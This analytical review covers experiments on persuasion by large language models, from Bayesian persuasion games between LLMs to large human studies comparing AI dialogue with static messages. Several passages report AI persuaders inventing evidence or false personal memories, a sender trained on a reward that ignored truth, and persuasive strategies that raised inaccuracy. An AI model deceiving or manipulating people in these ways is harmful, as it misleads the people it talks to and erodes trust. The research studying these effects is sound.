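In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a professor writes recommendation letters for his students, of whom one third are strong and the rest are weak. An employer gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one, while the professor gains 1 whenever a student gets the job. In the original model, the professor has only two messages, "hire" and "don't hire". His best strategy is to recommend every strong student and half of the weak ones, which leaves the employer just willing to hire, so two thirds of all students get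 jobs. In the verbal version, the state is a detailed description of the student and the message is a full letter.

Nobody can list every possible letter, so Li and colleagues search over instructions to the LLMs instead:

1. They start with one instruction for the sender and one for the receiver. The sender's might set how much detail the letter gives about the student's background.
2. The LLMs play the game under every combination of instructions, which produces a table of average payoffs.
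3. A standard solver finds an equilibrium of that table.
4. For each side, an LLM proposes an instruction that should do better against what the other side is now doing.
5. The process repeats until neither side has a new instruction to add.

The search can end too early if the LLM overlooks a better instruction.

Li and colleagues represent commitment by including in the receiver's prompt the parts of the sender's prompt that shape its messages. In games with several stages, they also rely on the record of earlier rounds, which the receiver can use to assess the sender. The receiver still has less information than the judge, who knew that the investigation flagged 3/7 of innocent defendants. For example, an employer who reads that the professor was told to be vague about weaknesses must still estimate how often a weak student gets a good letter.

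Li and colleagues report that their method reproduces the standard results, but the chat models they used as senders were poor at withholding information, so they had a second LLM score how much each message hid and the sender revise it. They also changed the courtroom example because LLMs had trouble designing an investigation. Their prosecutor selects from existing evidence, so the game is closer to the one with hand-picked witnesses than to the one where he must report every result.

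### A sender that describes its own honesty

In an ordinary conversation, the receiver isn't told the sender's rule beforehand, so He et al. have the sender state it. For example, a car seller tells the buyer to assume that if the car is bad, there is an 80% chance the seller is a liar and a 20% chance he is honest. An honest seller recommends only good cars and a liar recommends every car, so the seller is claiming to recommend all good cars and 80% of bad ones.

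In one of their scenarios, Alice wants her neighbour Bob to try vertical farming. It will go well with probability 0.8 and earn him 1, and otherwise it will cost him 5. Without further information he expects 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, so he refuses. Let λ be the probability that Alice recommends it when it would go badly. If she always recommends it when it would go well, Bob's expected payoff after a recommendation is

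(0.8 × 1 − 0.2λ × 5) / (0.8 + 0.2λ)

which is at least zero as long as λ is no more than 0.8. The setup for this scenario uses λ = 0.3, which gives him an expected gain of 0.58.

Now suppose Alice recommends vertical farming whatever she knows. The true λ is then 1, and Bob's expected payoff is −0.2 again. She can still tell him that λ is 0.3, because saying so doesn't lower her payoff and he can't check it. Her description of the rule is therefore cheap talk. A rational Bob should ignore it, because she would give the same description in either state.

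He and colleagues concede that a single exchange cannot provide full commitment, since the receiver can doubt any claim the sender makes about the rule. They respond that a sender who admits to some dishonesty is more believable than one who claims to be perfectly honest. That may be true of many listeners, but a dishonest sender can also admit to as much dishonesty as the receiver will tolerate. The admission would become a commitment only if something outside the conversation enforced it, such as a public record of Alice's past recommendations and how they turned out.

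When LLM receivers knew their payoffs, they accepted 98% of proposals from DeepSeek-V3.1 if it laid out the calculation, 83% if it conveyed the same logic in everyday words, and 58% if it simply tried to be persuasive. When neither side had the numbers and both had only the scenario to work from, everyday words did best, at 96%, compared with 87% for the calculation and 84% for simple persuasion. In a repeat with 1,000 new scenarios, the receivers' prompts explained Bayesian persuasion. The success rates for the calculation and everyday words were almost unchanged, but those for simple persuasion fell.

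These rates are hard to reconcile with rational receivers. Bob should accept only if he is at least 5/6 sure that the farming will go well, so by the average-belief rule even a committed Alice could persuade him at most 0.8/(5/6) = 96% of the time. Other scenarios have other limits, so the 98% average does not prove an error. But in the version with calculations, the sender's prompt and the example setup inserted into it contain the prior, the payoffs and the rule, but not the true state. If the sender has no other way to learn the state, its recommendation can't depend on it and so carries no information. A receiver who understood this would always refuse.

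Later tests suggest that the receivers believed the stated rule. After each of 9,720 further dialogues, He and colleagues asked the receiver how likely the sender was to recommend acceptance in the bad state. When the sender had shown its calculation, the answers almost exactly matched its stated rule. When it had used everyday words, receivers thought it more honest than it had claimed to be. He and colleagues interpret the first result as showing that the message conveyed the rule faithfully, but it also means that receivers accepted the rule without any way to check it. In a pilot with 30 scenarios, a receiver that reasoned more deeply about the sender's thinking was much more sceptical, and acceptance fell from 97% to 33%. When the sender addressed this scepticism, acceptance rose to 57%.

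The calculation also persuaded partly by its appearance. Receivers whose prompts explained Bayesian persuasion accepted in 80% of cases when the calculation was correct and 56% when it was incorrect, so they noticed errors. Yet they also accepted in 75% of cases when the calculation was in the same format but had no bearing on the decision. With 100 scenarios for each version, the difference between 80% and 75% could easily be due to chance.

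### One round against three

Cheng and You tested opinions on 475 claims (their appendix gives 375) from online debates and an existing dataset of persuasive arguments. One claim is that seat-belt laws exist partly to raise money from tickets. The receiver rates its support for a claim from 1 (completely oppose) to 7 (completely support) and asks a question. The sender, which always argues for the claim, replies, and the receiver rates its support again. The exchange stops there or continues for three rounds.

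The table gives the average change in support after one round and after three. The small Llama model has 3 billion parameters, and the receivers have 7 or 8 billion.

| Receiver | DeepSeek-R1 as sender | Small Llama before training | Small Llama after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.23, then 1.27 | −0.01, then 0.21 | 0.03, then 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71, then 1.06 | 0.61, then 0.80 | 0.71, then 0.86 |
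| Mistral-7B | 1.48, then 1.81 | 1.21, then 1.34 | 1.45, then 1.67 |

With Llama as the receiver, R1 was more than five times as persuasive in three rounds as in one. Cheng and You conclude that a model's persuasive power grows disproportionately when it can adapt its strategy. But with Mistral as the receiver, three rounds had only 1.2 times the effect of one, and a single message moved Mistral further than three rounds moved Llama. Cheng and You note that Llama was the hardest receiver to persuade in one round, but Qwen was harder than Llama in three.

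The choice of receiver mattered more than the choice of sender in Cheng and You's experiment. The one-round effect on Llama ranged from 0.01 to 0.23 across the seven senders, while R1's one-round effect ranged from 0.23 to 1.48 across the three receivers. Even the untrained small Llama moved Mistral about five times as far with one message as R1 moved the Llama receiver. The experiment supports the claim that three rounds move these models more than one, but it gives no general figure for how much more, because the benefit of dialogue was modest with Mistral as the receiver and very large with Llama.

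Part of the Llama receiver's large increase may also come from a tendency to delay agreement. People who read its conversations noted that it kept asking for more information and sometimes repeated questions the sender had just answered. If a receiver withholds agreement until it gets another reply, any first message will look weak.

### What the extra rounds add

Over three rounds, the receiver reads three arguments instead of one and has more chances to revise its score. The sender also gets a different prompt, which tells it to maximise its long-run payoff. Cheng and You did not test a receiver that got all three arguments at once, or a sender that ignored the receiver's questions. Their comparison therefore can't show how much of the increase comes from adapting to replies rather than from the additional arguments.

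As with the noisy judge, extra rounds can also raise the success rate just by giving the sender more attempts. Suppose each message has an independent 60% chance of being accepted and the experimenter counts any acceptance as a success. Three messages then succeed with probability 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, even if the sender learns nothing from the replies. If instead 60% of receivers would accept every message and the others would accept none, three messages succeed only 60% of the time. A fair comparison would therefore give the same receivers three messages that the sender wrote without seeing their replies.

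He and colleagues also ran a three-round test in which DeepSeek-V3.1 tried to persuade GPT-5. The everyday-language method kept a high success rate in all three rounds. A sender that began with calculations and then switched to everyday language did better in later rounds than one that used only calculations. But in each later round, the sender devised a new rule in response to the receiver's last reply, whereas a committed sender would have announced at the start what it would do after every possible reply. Even if the first description had been binding, the sender could still have chosen new rules in later rounds.

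Cheng and You connect their three-round results to Ely's theory of the worker and the beep, in which delay helps the sender because the state changes and the worker acts throughout. In the simulation, the sender's prompt describes an evolving state, but the claim stays the same and only the final opinion counts. The collapse argument fits a fixed state better. It holds that a committed sender facing a Bayesian gains nothing from extra rounds. The increase from one round to three therefore shows that at least one of the argument's assumptions fails here, and commitment is the most obvious candidate.

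Cheng and You also found that larger models' messages became less similar to one another as the conversation went on, which they interpret as strategic disclosure. Their measure captures how varied the messages are, not how much they reveal about whether the claim is true. A sender who made three unrelated bad arguments would look as strategic as one who released three pieces of evidence in a planned order.

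The sender can also make things up, unlike the prosecutor in Bayesian persuasion, who can choose his investigation but can't invent its result. In one conversation, R1 told the receiver, without giving a source, that seat-belt violations bring in billions in ticket revenue every year, and the receiver began to lean towards the claim. A receiver whose prompt describes the sender as objective has little reason to distinguish selected evidence from invented evidence.

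The average-belief rule provides a rough test of whether these receivers are Bayesian. A Bayesian receiver's beliefs should not rise on average if it understands the sender. Suppose it reports its average belief on the scale, rounded to the nearest point. Rounding can lower the first score by at most half a point and raise the last by at most half a point, so the average score should rise by no more than one point. In R1's three-round results, the rise was larger than this with all three receivers. Either the receivers were not Bayesian in this sense, or the claims were better founded on the whole than the receivers first believed.

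### Training a sender against a simulated receiver

Cheng and You also used reinforcement learning to train the small Llama model to write messages that raised the Llama-3.1-8B receiver's support. The reward depended only on this support, so a false argument received the same reward as a true one if it had the same effect.

The sender's three-round effect on the Llama receiver rose from 0.21 to 0.38 after training on about 2,700 cases, while its one-round effect stayed close to zero. Cheng and You describe the trained model as comparable to larger ones. Its three-round effect was close to that of Llama-3.3-70B (0.44) but far below that of R1 (1.27).

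The trained sender also did better against the two receivers it had not trained with. Its three-round effect on Mistral rose by 0.33, about twice the improvement against the receiver it had trained with, but its effect on Qwen rose by only 0.06. Cheng and You infer that the sender learned more than how to persuade one particular model. The Mistral results support this, but different LLMs may share weaknesses that people lack. For example, if LLM receivers are swayed by text that looks like a calculation, training against them would reinforce that style whether or not people found it convincing. The study did not test the trained sender on people.

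### How far LLM receivers resemble people

Small models acting as receivers accept a sender's proposal too readily. He and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.1 write ordinary persuasive messages to receivers that knew their payoffs, in scenarios where accepting was a bad choice without further information. Google's Gemma-3-1B accepted 98% of the time, GPT-5 33%, and another copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 15%. He and colleagues link the small models' behaviour to sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to validate the opinions users express. In a simulation the sender takes the user's place, so a sycophantic receiver agrees with whoever is trying to persuade it. The larger models are better at rejecting weak arguments, but this doesn't make them more like people, who may be easier to persuade than GPT-5 and harder to persuade than Gemma.

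Acceptance can also rise with little change in belief. In the 9,720 dialogues, receivers whose prompts explained Bayesian persuasion accepted roughly when their stated beliefs justified it. Receivers without the explanation accepted as often, although their stated belief that the proposal would turn out well rose by only about 0.04.

To check their simulation, Cheng and You recruited 45 people, who read conversations between R1 and the Llama receiver and provided 149 sets of ratings. They judged that the receiver had moved in a reasonable direction 77% of the time in the first round and 85% in the third, and rated the size of its changes at about 5 out of 7 for reasonableness. The behaviour looked plausible to most readers, but they did not report their own opinions of the claims before and after the arguments, so the study has no human result to compare with 0.23 and 1.27. They also rated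 only the Llama receiver, and might have found Mistral's larger changes less reasonable.

He and colleagues had 25 AI researchers, mostly graduate students, compare pairs of messages on qualities such as credibility and fluency. They report that readers preferred messages from their two methods 63% of the time, but this includes comparisons between the two methods, which one of them always wins. Without those comparisons, the figure is 55%. Readers found the two methods' messages more persuasive, credible and logical than the ordinary ones, but not more fluent or more moving. As in Cheng and You's check, the readers judged the messages but were not the people the sender was trying to persuade.

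*Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) compares LLMs and people more closely. It studies framing, meaning wording that shifts the receiver's prior before the sender's evidence arrives. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and 55 people were each given a clothing company's slogan and product description and asked to judge how a fashion-conscious customer would see the products, for example as chic and durable or as functional but not durable. GPT-5.2's estimates were very close to the human average, and Claude ranked the possibilities in the same order as people did.

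This is encouraging for a single text, but people were again predicting what somebody else would think. The methods also differed, since the models stated probabilities while Dütting and colleagues calculated people's probabilities from their choices between two possibilities at a time. A model that matches people's first impressions could still respond differently from them when somebody answers its objections, which is what matters in a dialogue.

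A sender who relies on a simulated receiver can lose everything if the real receiver's belief is slightly lower than he expects, like the prosecutor who aims for exactly 50%. Dütting and colleagues prove that this danger comes from keeping the rule fixed. If the sender knows the receiver's true prior and can adjust his rule to it, a small change in the prior reduces his payoff only slightly. When 30% of defendants are guilty but the judge starts out believing the share is 29%, the prosecutor can still win 59% of cases.

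The models' estimates also varied less than the human ones. A simulation that gets the average right can still mislead a sender if it understates how much people differ. Suppose half of all judges start at 25% and half at 35%, while every simulated judge starts at 30%. With his investigation, the prosecutor would win 60% of cases in the simulation. With the real judges, a "guilty" report would persuade only those who started at 35%, so he would win 30%.

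## Experiments comparing an AI dialogue with a single message

LLM receivers changed their opinions more after three rounds than after one. Experimenters can test whether people do too by randomly assigning participants either to talk with an AI system or to read a text it wrote, then comparing how far each group's opinions move. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran very large experiments of this kind in 2024 and 2025 and found a clear advantage for dialogue. Two smaller studies found little or none. All three studies measured the immediate effect of a whole conversation, which includes more than the effect of replying to what the participant says.

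### Dialogue against 200 words

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited adults in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Across three experiments, 42,357 people took part a total of 76,977 times. The researchers used 19 LLMs and 707 political positions from the left and right. One position was that the country should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing become more expensive.

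Each experiment followed the same steps:

1. The participant answers three questions about a position, which give a score from 0 (total opposition) to 100 (total support), and explains her view in writing.
2. She talks with a model that has instructions to persuade her of the position. In two of the experiments, some participants read a persuasive message of about 200 words instead. A control group gets something non-political, such as a chat about cats or office work.
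3. She answers the three questions again.

The effect of a conversation or message is the difference between the average final score of the group that received it and that of the control group. Participants had to take between two and ten turns, where a turn is one message from the participant and the model's reply. They received the same fee however long they stayed, but the persuasive conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average.

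Only two models wrote static messages, so the study has two direct comparisons of the formats.

| Model | Readers | Talkers | Effect of the message | Extra effect of dialogue (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,503 | 6,686 | 6.1 points | 2.94 points (1.45 to 4.43) |
| GPT-4.5 | 926 | 2,625 | 6.9 points | 3.60 points (2.55 to 4.65) |

A group that would average 50 without persuasion would average about 57 after reading GPT-4.5's message and 60.5 after talking with it. Hackenburg and colleagues report that conversation had a 52% larger effect than the message for GPT-4.5 and a 41% larger effect for GPT-4o. However, GPT-4o's extra 2.94 points are 48% of the 6.1 points they give for its message.

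With both models, the static message had about two thirds of the dialogue's effect. An adult can read 200 words in about a minute, so the message had far more effect per minute. A dialogue works better if the audience will spend nine minutes on it, but a static message may work better if they will spend only one.

### A month later

Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first experiment after a month. Each had completed two parts on different topics. Among those who had talked with GPT-4o, 36% of the immediate effect remained for the first topic and 42% for the second. The researchers conclude that conversation with an AI system can change attitudes durably.

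The supplement also gives results for people who read GPT-4o's message on the first topic, and the message lasted better than the dialogue.

| Format | Immediate effect | Effect after a month | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static message | 6.05 points | 3.00 points | 50% |
| Dialogue | 8.80 points | 3.17 points | 36% |

In the direct comparison, the dialogue's advantage over the single message fell from 2.94 points to 0.10, a decline that would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.019). The remaining difference is imprecisely estimated, and the standard errors are compatible with a lasting advantage of nearly 2 points for either format.

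The first experiment is evidence that the effect of AI persuasion lasts, but not that the added effect of conversation over a single message does. That added effect may have come from details that people soon forgot, or from reluctance to disagree with a partner they had just been talking to. The data are consistent with both explanations. There was no comparable follow-up for GPT-4.5, for which conversation had the larger immediate advantage.

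### Model size and training

Opinion change varied more between models than between the two formats. In the first experiment, the smallest model, a version of Qwen with half a billion parameters, moved opinions by 1.2 points, while Llama-3.1-405B, with 405 billion, moved them by 8.7. Across all three experiments, a tenfold increase in the computation used in a model's initial training was associated with an extra 1.59 points.

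Size mattered less among the most advanced models, which their developers had trained further using different, mostly secret methods. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the researchers believe the two are the same size. They estimate that a hundredfold increase in computation would add 3.19 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade. They first had Llama models imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations from the first experiment, which produced no significant gain. Their second method used a reward model, a separate model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the sender wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

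The hotel experiments had suggested that this kind of prediction was possible. The reward model added 2.32 points to the Llama models' baseline of 7.3. It made a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For the commercial models it added only 0.63 points to a baseline of 9.8, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for choosing among them to matter much.

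Personal information made less difference. In some conversations the model or the reward model had the participant's initial score and written explanation, sometimes along with details such as age and party. This added 0.43 points on average. Knowing someone's views probably helps more than this, because a model without this information can learn them from the participant's first few replies.

### Information and the number of turns

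The researchers also varied the sender's strategy by giving each model one of eight sets of instructions. The most successful instructions were to concentrate on facts and evidence. Those conversations moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told simply to be as persuasive as it could.

Deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's views before arguing, did worse than the simple instruction, even though it produced the longest conversations. In the third experiment, participants sent OpenAI's models an average of 6.7 messages under deep canvassing and 5.5 under the information strategy. If turns were persuasive in themselves, deep canvassing should have had an advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues note that it might work better with a human persuader, for example if people think an AI system has less empathy.

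The researchers measured how much information each conversation contained by having GPT-4o count its checkable claims. GPT-4o's counts agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. Strategies that produced more claims were more persuasive, by about 0.30 points per extra claim. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable differences between experimental conditions, and 75% for the commercial models alone.

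This is good evidence that information matters, but weaker evidence that the number of claims does. The researchers randomly assigned strategies rather than claims, and a strategy that adds facts also changes the tone and structure of a conversation. The correlation across strategies was 0.77, but its interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99. The reward model also added only 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models. At 0.30 points per claim, that would increase persuasion by about 0.35 points, but the actual gain was 2.32. The reward model may have selected better arguments as well as more of them.

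An informed receiver would give little weight to the number of claims. LLMs can produce supporting facts for positions on both sides of politics, so a long list is mainly evidence that the sender was instructed to argue. The participants behaved more like the naive receiver, who treats a prosecutor's chosen witnesses as an impartial sample. Some may also have mistaken the model for a neutral assistant, since the consent form mentioned a possible conversation with an AI model and the debriefing came only at the end.

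### More claims and more errors

Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. They counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81% did. The model's ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o used the information strategy, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other strategies, it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. A typical conversation thus contained nine or ten inaccurate claims with the information strategy and about two with the others. GPT-4.5 was also less accurate when it used the information strategy, and the reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

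The inaccurate claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. In one condition, the researchers told Llama-3.1-405B to use made-up information. Compared with the ordinary information strategy, this raised its share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points but did not make it more persuasive. The change in accuracy was small, so this is a weak test. In a separate analysis, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. A model may get more facts wrong when it tries to supply many of them quickly.

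Finally, the researchers estimated how persuasive a sender could be if it combined the best model, training and strategy. They used part of the data to predict which conditions would work best and measured the effect in the rest. The 500 conversations with the largest predicted effects moved opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. These conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, 30% of them inaccurate.

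### Six turns about immigration and schools

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear benefit from conversation. They ran two experiments in the United States in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on the teaching of controversial topics in schools with 1,819. GPT-4 always argued against the participant's existing view, in one of four formats:

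- a single generic message;
- a single message that used the participant's personal traits and beliefs;
- a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued directly;
- a six-turn motivational interview, in which GPT-4 encouraged the participant to find her own reasons to change her mind.

The researchers expected the effects to increase in that order. Opinions moved by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points relative to the control groups in nearly every condition. Neither tailoring nor direct conversation clearly worked better than the generic message. The motivational interview was often the least effective format, and it had no significant effect on opinions about immigration.

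This experiment controls for content better than Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison. Argyle and colleagues had GPT-4o write a one-sentence summary of the main argument each participant received. When they plotted numerical representations of the summaries' meaning, the arguments overlapped strongly across formats. But two texts can share a main argument even if one supports it with two facts and the other with ten.

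The motivational interview comes closer to interaction without added information, because GPT-4 offered no new arguments and worked with what the participant said. Its weak results are consistent with those for deep canvassing. In both studies, encouraging people to talk changed their opinions less than giving them arguments did.

Conversation had one distinct effect, on how participants saw people who disagreed with them. After both kinds of conversation about schools, participants were more willing to respect these people and see them as reasonable. Argyle and colleagues suggest this may be because GPT-4 often used tolerance as an argument on that topic. Neither kind of conversation about immigration had this effect.

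The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect differences between formats larger than about 1.5 percentage points, so they would probably have noticed an advantage of 3 points. But their messages had much smaller effects than those of Hackenburg and colleagues. If dialogue increases a message's effect by about half, as it did for Hackenburg and colleagues, it would add only 1.5 points to a 3-point effect, which is at the limit of what Argyle and colleagues could detect.

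The effects may have been smaller because the conversations were shorter, lasting a few minutes at most, the model was older, and the outcome questions were broader. Hackenburg and colleagues asked about the exact policy the model had defended, while the immigration study averaged answers on border spending, the number of immigrants and business visas. An argument about one of these might not change a participant's views on the others.

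### A chat on Telegram

In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, Havin and Kleinman (2025) tried to make the conversation more natural. Their main experiment had 200 participants and took place entirely in Hebrew. The participants answered five yes-or-no questions on Israeli policy, such as whether to tax foods high in saturated fat. They then either chatted about all five on Telegram or read one paragraph on each. The chat partner or paragraph author was either another person or a GPT-4 bot, and participants knew which. The chats had no limit on the number or length of messages.

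Each of the four groups had 50 people, who gave 250 answers. The table shows how many answers changed between the first questionnaire and the second.

| Partner or author | Chat | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 bot | 19.2% | 18.4% |
| Person | 23.6% | 21.2% |

For the bot, the two formats differed by two answers out of 250. Havin and Kleinman conclude that reading a paragraph was as effective as talking to a partner. They support this with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses fit the data. As labelled, these figures would normally favour a difference between the formats, but the researchers interpret them as favouring no difference, which fits the percentages better.

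The experiment is too small to rule out a sizeable advantage for the chat. Even if all 250 answers in each group were independent, the share of answers changed could plausibly be up to 8 percentage points higher for the bot's chat than for its paragraphs. That would be a relative gain of about 40%, similar to the one Hackenburg and colleagues report for GPT-4o.

The outcome also measures change rather than persuasion. The bot's opinions were random, so it often agreed with the participant from the start, and an answer that moved away from the bot's view counted the same as one that moved towards it. Every group had a chat or a text, so nobody knows how many answers would have changed without either. People who moved from firm opposition to near indifference but still answered "no" didn't count as having changed.

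The totals may hide a difference between the chats and the paragraphs. Participants were generally more likely to change an answer if their partner had disagreed with them, and this tendency was stronger in the chats. Those who read the bot's paragraphs did not consistently keep their answers when the bot had initially agreed with them. Some of their changes may therefore have been random, while more of the changes in the chats may have been responses to what the bot said. Measuring movement towards the bot's position would have tested this directly.

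### More material, more time or a reply

When a conversation persuades people more than a short message does, several causes may contribute. A participant might oppose the zero-emissions target because she worries about her heating bill. In a nine-minute dialogue, she reads more arguments than would fit in 200 words, spends longer thinking about the subject, and puts her own view into words several times. She may also feel some social pressure to concede. Finally, when she mentions her heating bill, the model can respond with an argument about heating bills, and this is the only one of these causes that depends on the model reading her reply.

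Extra facts alone probably do not explain the whole 2.94-point advantage of dialogue with GPT-4o over a static message. At 0.30 points per claim, the dialogue would need about ten more claims than the message, but the average dialogue across the study contained only 5.6. Even if the message had contained no checkable claims, the difference would account for less than 2 points. This estimate is rough because GPT-4o may have made more claims than the average model, and the figure of 0.30 comes from comparing strategies, not formats. The rest of the advantage could come from arguments that nobody can fact-check, from the extra time, or from the replies.

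The two formats also had different instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues assigned each dialogue one of the eight strategies but did not assign any to the static messages. Some of these strategies did worse than a simple instruction to persuade, so the dialogue average may understate the advantage of a well-designed conversation. But the average also includes the information strategy, and a static message with equally strong instructions to supply facts might have narrowed the gap.

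Comparing longer and shorter conversations within the dialogue group cannot show whether extra turns make the dialogue more persuasive, because participants decided when to stop. If people who sent ten messages changed their minds more than people who sent two, the extra turns might have persuaded them, or people who were already open to persuasion might have found the conversation more interesting and stayed longer.

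### A comparison that would isolate the reply

An experiment could separate these causes with four groups, all of which receive arguments from the same model on the same position:

| Group | What the participant gets |
|---|---|
| A | A message of 200 words |
| B | A longer text, with as many words and claims as a typical dialogue |
| C | The same longer text in instalments, with a response from her after each one that the model never sees |
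| D | A dialogue with the same number of rounds, words and claims, in which the model reads her responses |

The difference between A and B is the effect of more material. The difference between B and C is the effect of pacing, time and writing down one's own thoughts. The difference between C and D is the effect of the model replying to what the participant says.

The model should receive the participant's initial explanation of her view in all four groups or in none. Otherwise the dialogue's measured effect would include the effect of information that a single message could also have used. Hackenburg and colleagues partly did this in their first experiment, where half of the static messages and half of the dialogues drew on that explanation.

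Matching the claims is difficult because a model that answers objections chooses its facts in response to them. Researchers can show each participant in group C the model's half of someone else's dialogue, so that both groups read the same words. But a participant who worries about heating bills may get an answer to someone else's worry about electric cars, and will notice that the text doesn't address her concern. The comparison would then exaggerate the benefit of replying, because it would compare a good dialogue with a worse message than a competent writer would produce.

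The other solution is to match only the number of claims and let the model plan group C's text to answer the objections it expects. This tests whether a sender gains by waiting to hear objections instead of guessing them. The gain should be small when most people share the same few objections, because a good text can cover them all, and larger when objections vary, because a text that answers everyone would be too long to read.

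Such an experiment would also need many participants. Given the variation in scores in the GPT-4.5 comparison, reliably detecting a 2-point difference between two groups would require about 800 people in each, and detecting a 1-point difference would require about 3,100 in each. The difference between C and D is only part of the 3 or 4 points that separate a dialogue from a short message, so it is safer to plan for the larger groups.

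Hackenburg and colleagues compared A with D in large samples but did not equalize the amount of material. Argyle and colleagues made the same comparison and checked that the main arguments were similar, but did not match the number of supporting facts or the time. Havin and Kleinman gave their bot similar instructions for both formats, but its paragraphs and chats differed in length and pace. None of the three studies included group B or C. The advantages of 2.94 and 3.60 points therefore combine the effects of more material, more time and the replies. A study that separated these effects would also need to question people again a month later, because an effect of the replies seen right after the conversation may fade, as GPT-4o's advantage did.

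## Experiments on why AI dialogue persuades and how people respond

Researchers can also study why an AI dialogue persuades people by keeping the dialogue and changing something about it, such as who the persuader is, how much it may write, whether it may lie, or what the participant believes about the persuader.

### A quiz with a hidden motive

The experiment closest to a sender–receiver game is a quiz in which both sides could earn money. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 Americans each answered ten questions with two possible answers. 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, a random draw determined whether the persuader argued for the right or the wrong answer. The most accurate quiz-takers and the most successful human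 persuaders earned a £10 bonus, twice the basic fee.

Quiz-takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI system and might not be helpful, but they didn't know whether it was steering them toward the right or the wrong answer. When Claude had to mislead someone about which ship Darwin sailed on, it said that the ship was the Endeavour and that it remembered studying this in a history of science class.

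| | Alone | Human persuader | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the persuader's answer, all questions | – | 59.9% | 67.5% |
| Chose it when it was right | – | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Chose it when it was wrong | – | 35.4% | 45.7% |
| Correct answers when the persuader was helping | 70.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers when the persuader was misleading | 70.2% | 62.4% | 55.1% |

(For questions about future events, persuaders saw only a recent trend, so "right" in the second and third rows means in line with the trend.)

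A coin toss determines the persuader's motive, so the persuader recommends the right answer half the time, whichever answer that is. The recommendation alone therefore carries no information about which answer is right. A quiz-taker who ignored it would agree with it 50% of the time. Quiz-takers agreed with human persuaders 60% of the time and with Claude 67.5% of the time, so they trusted both too much for this game.

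Their trust made little difference to their accuracy on average. Over both kinds of question, people who chatted with Claude gave 68.8% correct answers, compared with 70.2% for those who worked alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with human persuaders also averaged 70.2%. Misleading advice lowered accuracy about as much as helpful advice raised it. If Claude had been helping in more than about 55% of cases, people would have done better listening to it than working alone.

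So the quiz-takers may have applied a sensible habit in an unusual setting. Someone who is 70% sure of her own answer should switch if she thinks the adviser is more than 70% likely to be helping. Most advisers outside the laboratory may well be that likely to help, and nobody told the quiz-takers that this one helped only half the time.

They also became more careful during the quiz. Liu and colleagues revealed the answers only at the end, but people could spot misleading advice on questions they already knew, so extra rounds helped them by revealing something about their partner. Claude's lead over human persuaders started at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point with each question. Compliance with Claude's misleading advice fell by 1.6 points per question, while compliance with its truthful advice showed no clear decline. After quiz-takers had stayed at least 80% sure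 of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. There was no such difference with human persuaders, so the gap probably isn't just due to some people being stubborn throughout.

In a second experiment with 559 people, the model DeepSeek v3 did not clearly outperform human persuaders overall. It misled people more often than humans did, in 34.7% of cases compared with 28.2%, but the human figure came from the first experiment.

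### Expert persuaders

The human persuaders in the quiz were ordinary online workers, who wrote an average of 14 words per chat, compared with Claude's 70. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited much stronger human persuaders. Their four experiments involved 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Three of the experiments measured support for British policies on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers instructed the AI persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to focus on information, and did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI system.

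| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect on support | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 earlier conversations | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research on topics they chose | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
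| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The last lead compares the debaters only with AI conversations from the same experiment. The AI's lead before coaching was 6.0 points by the same comparison.

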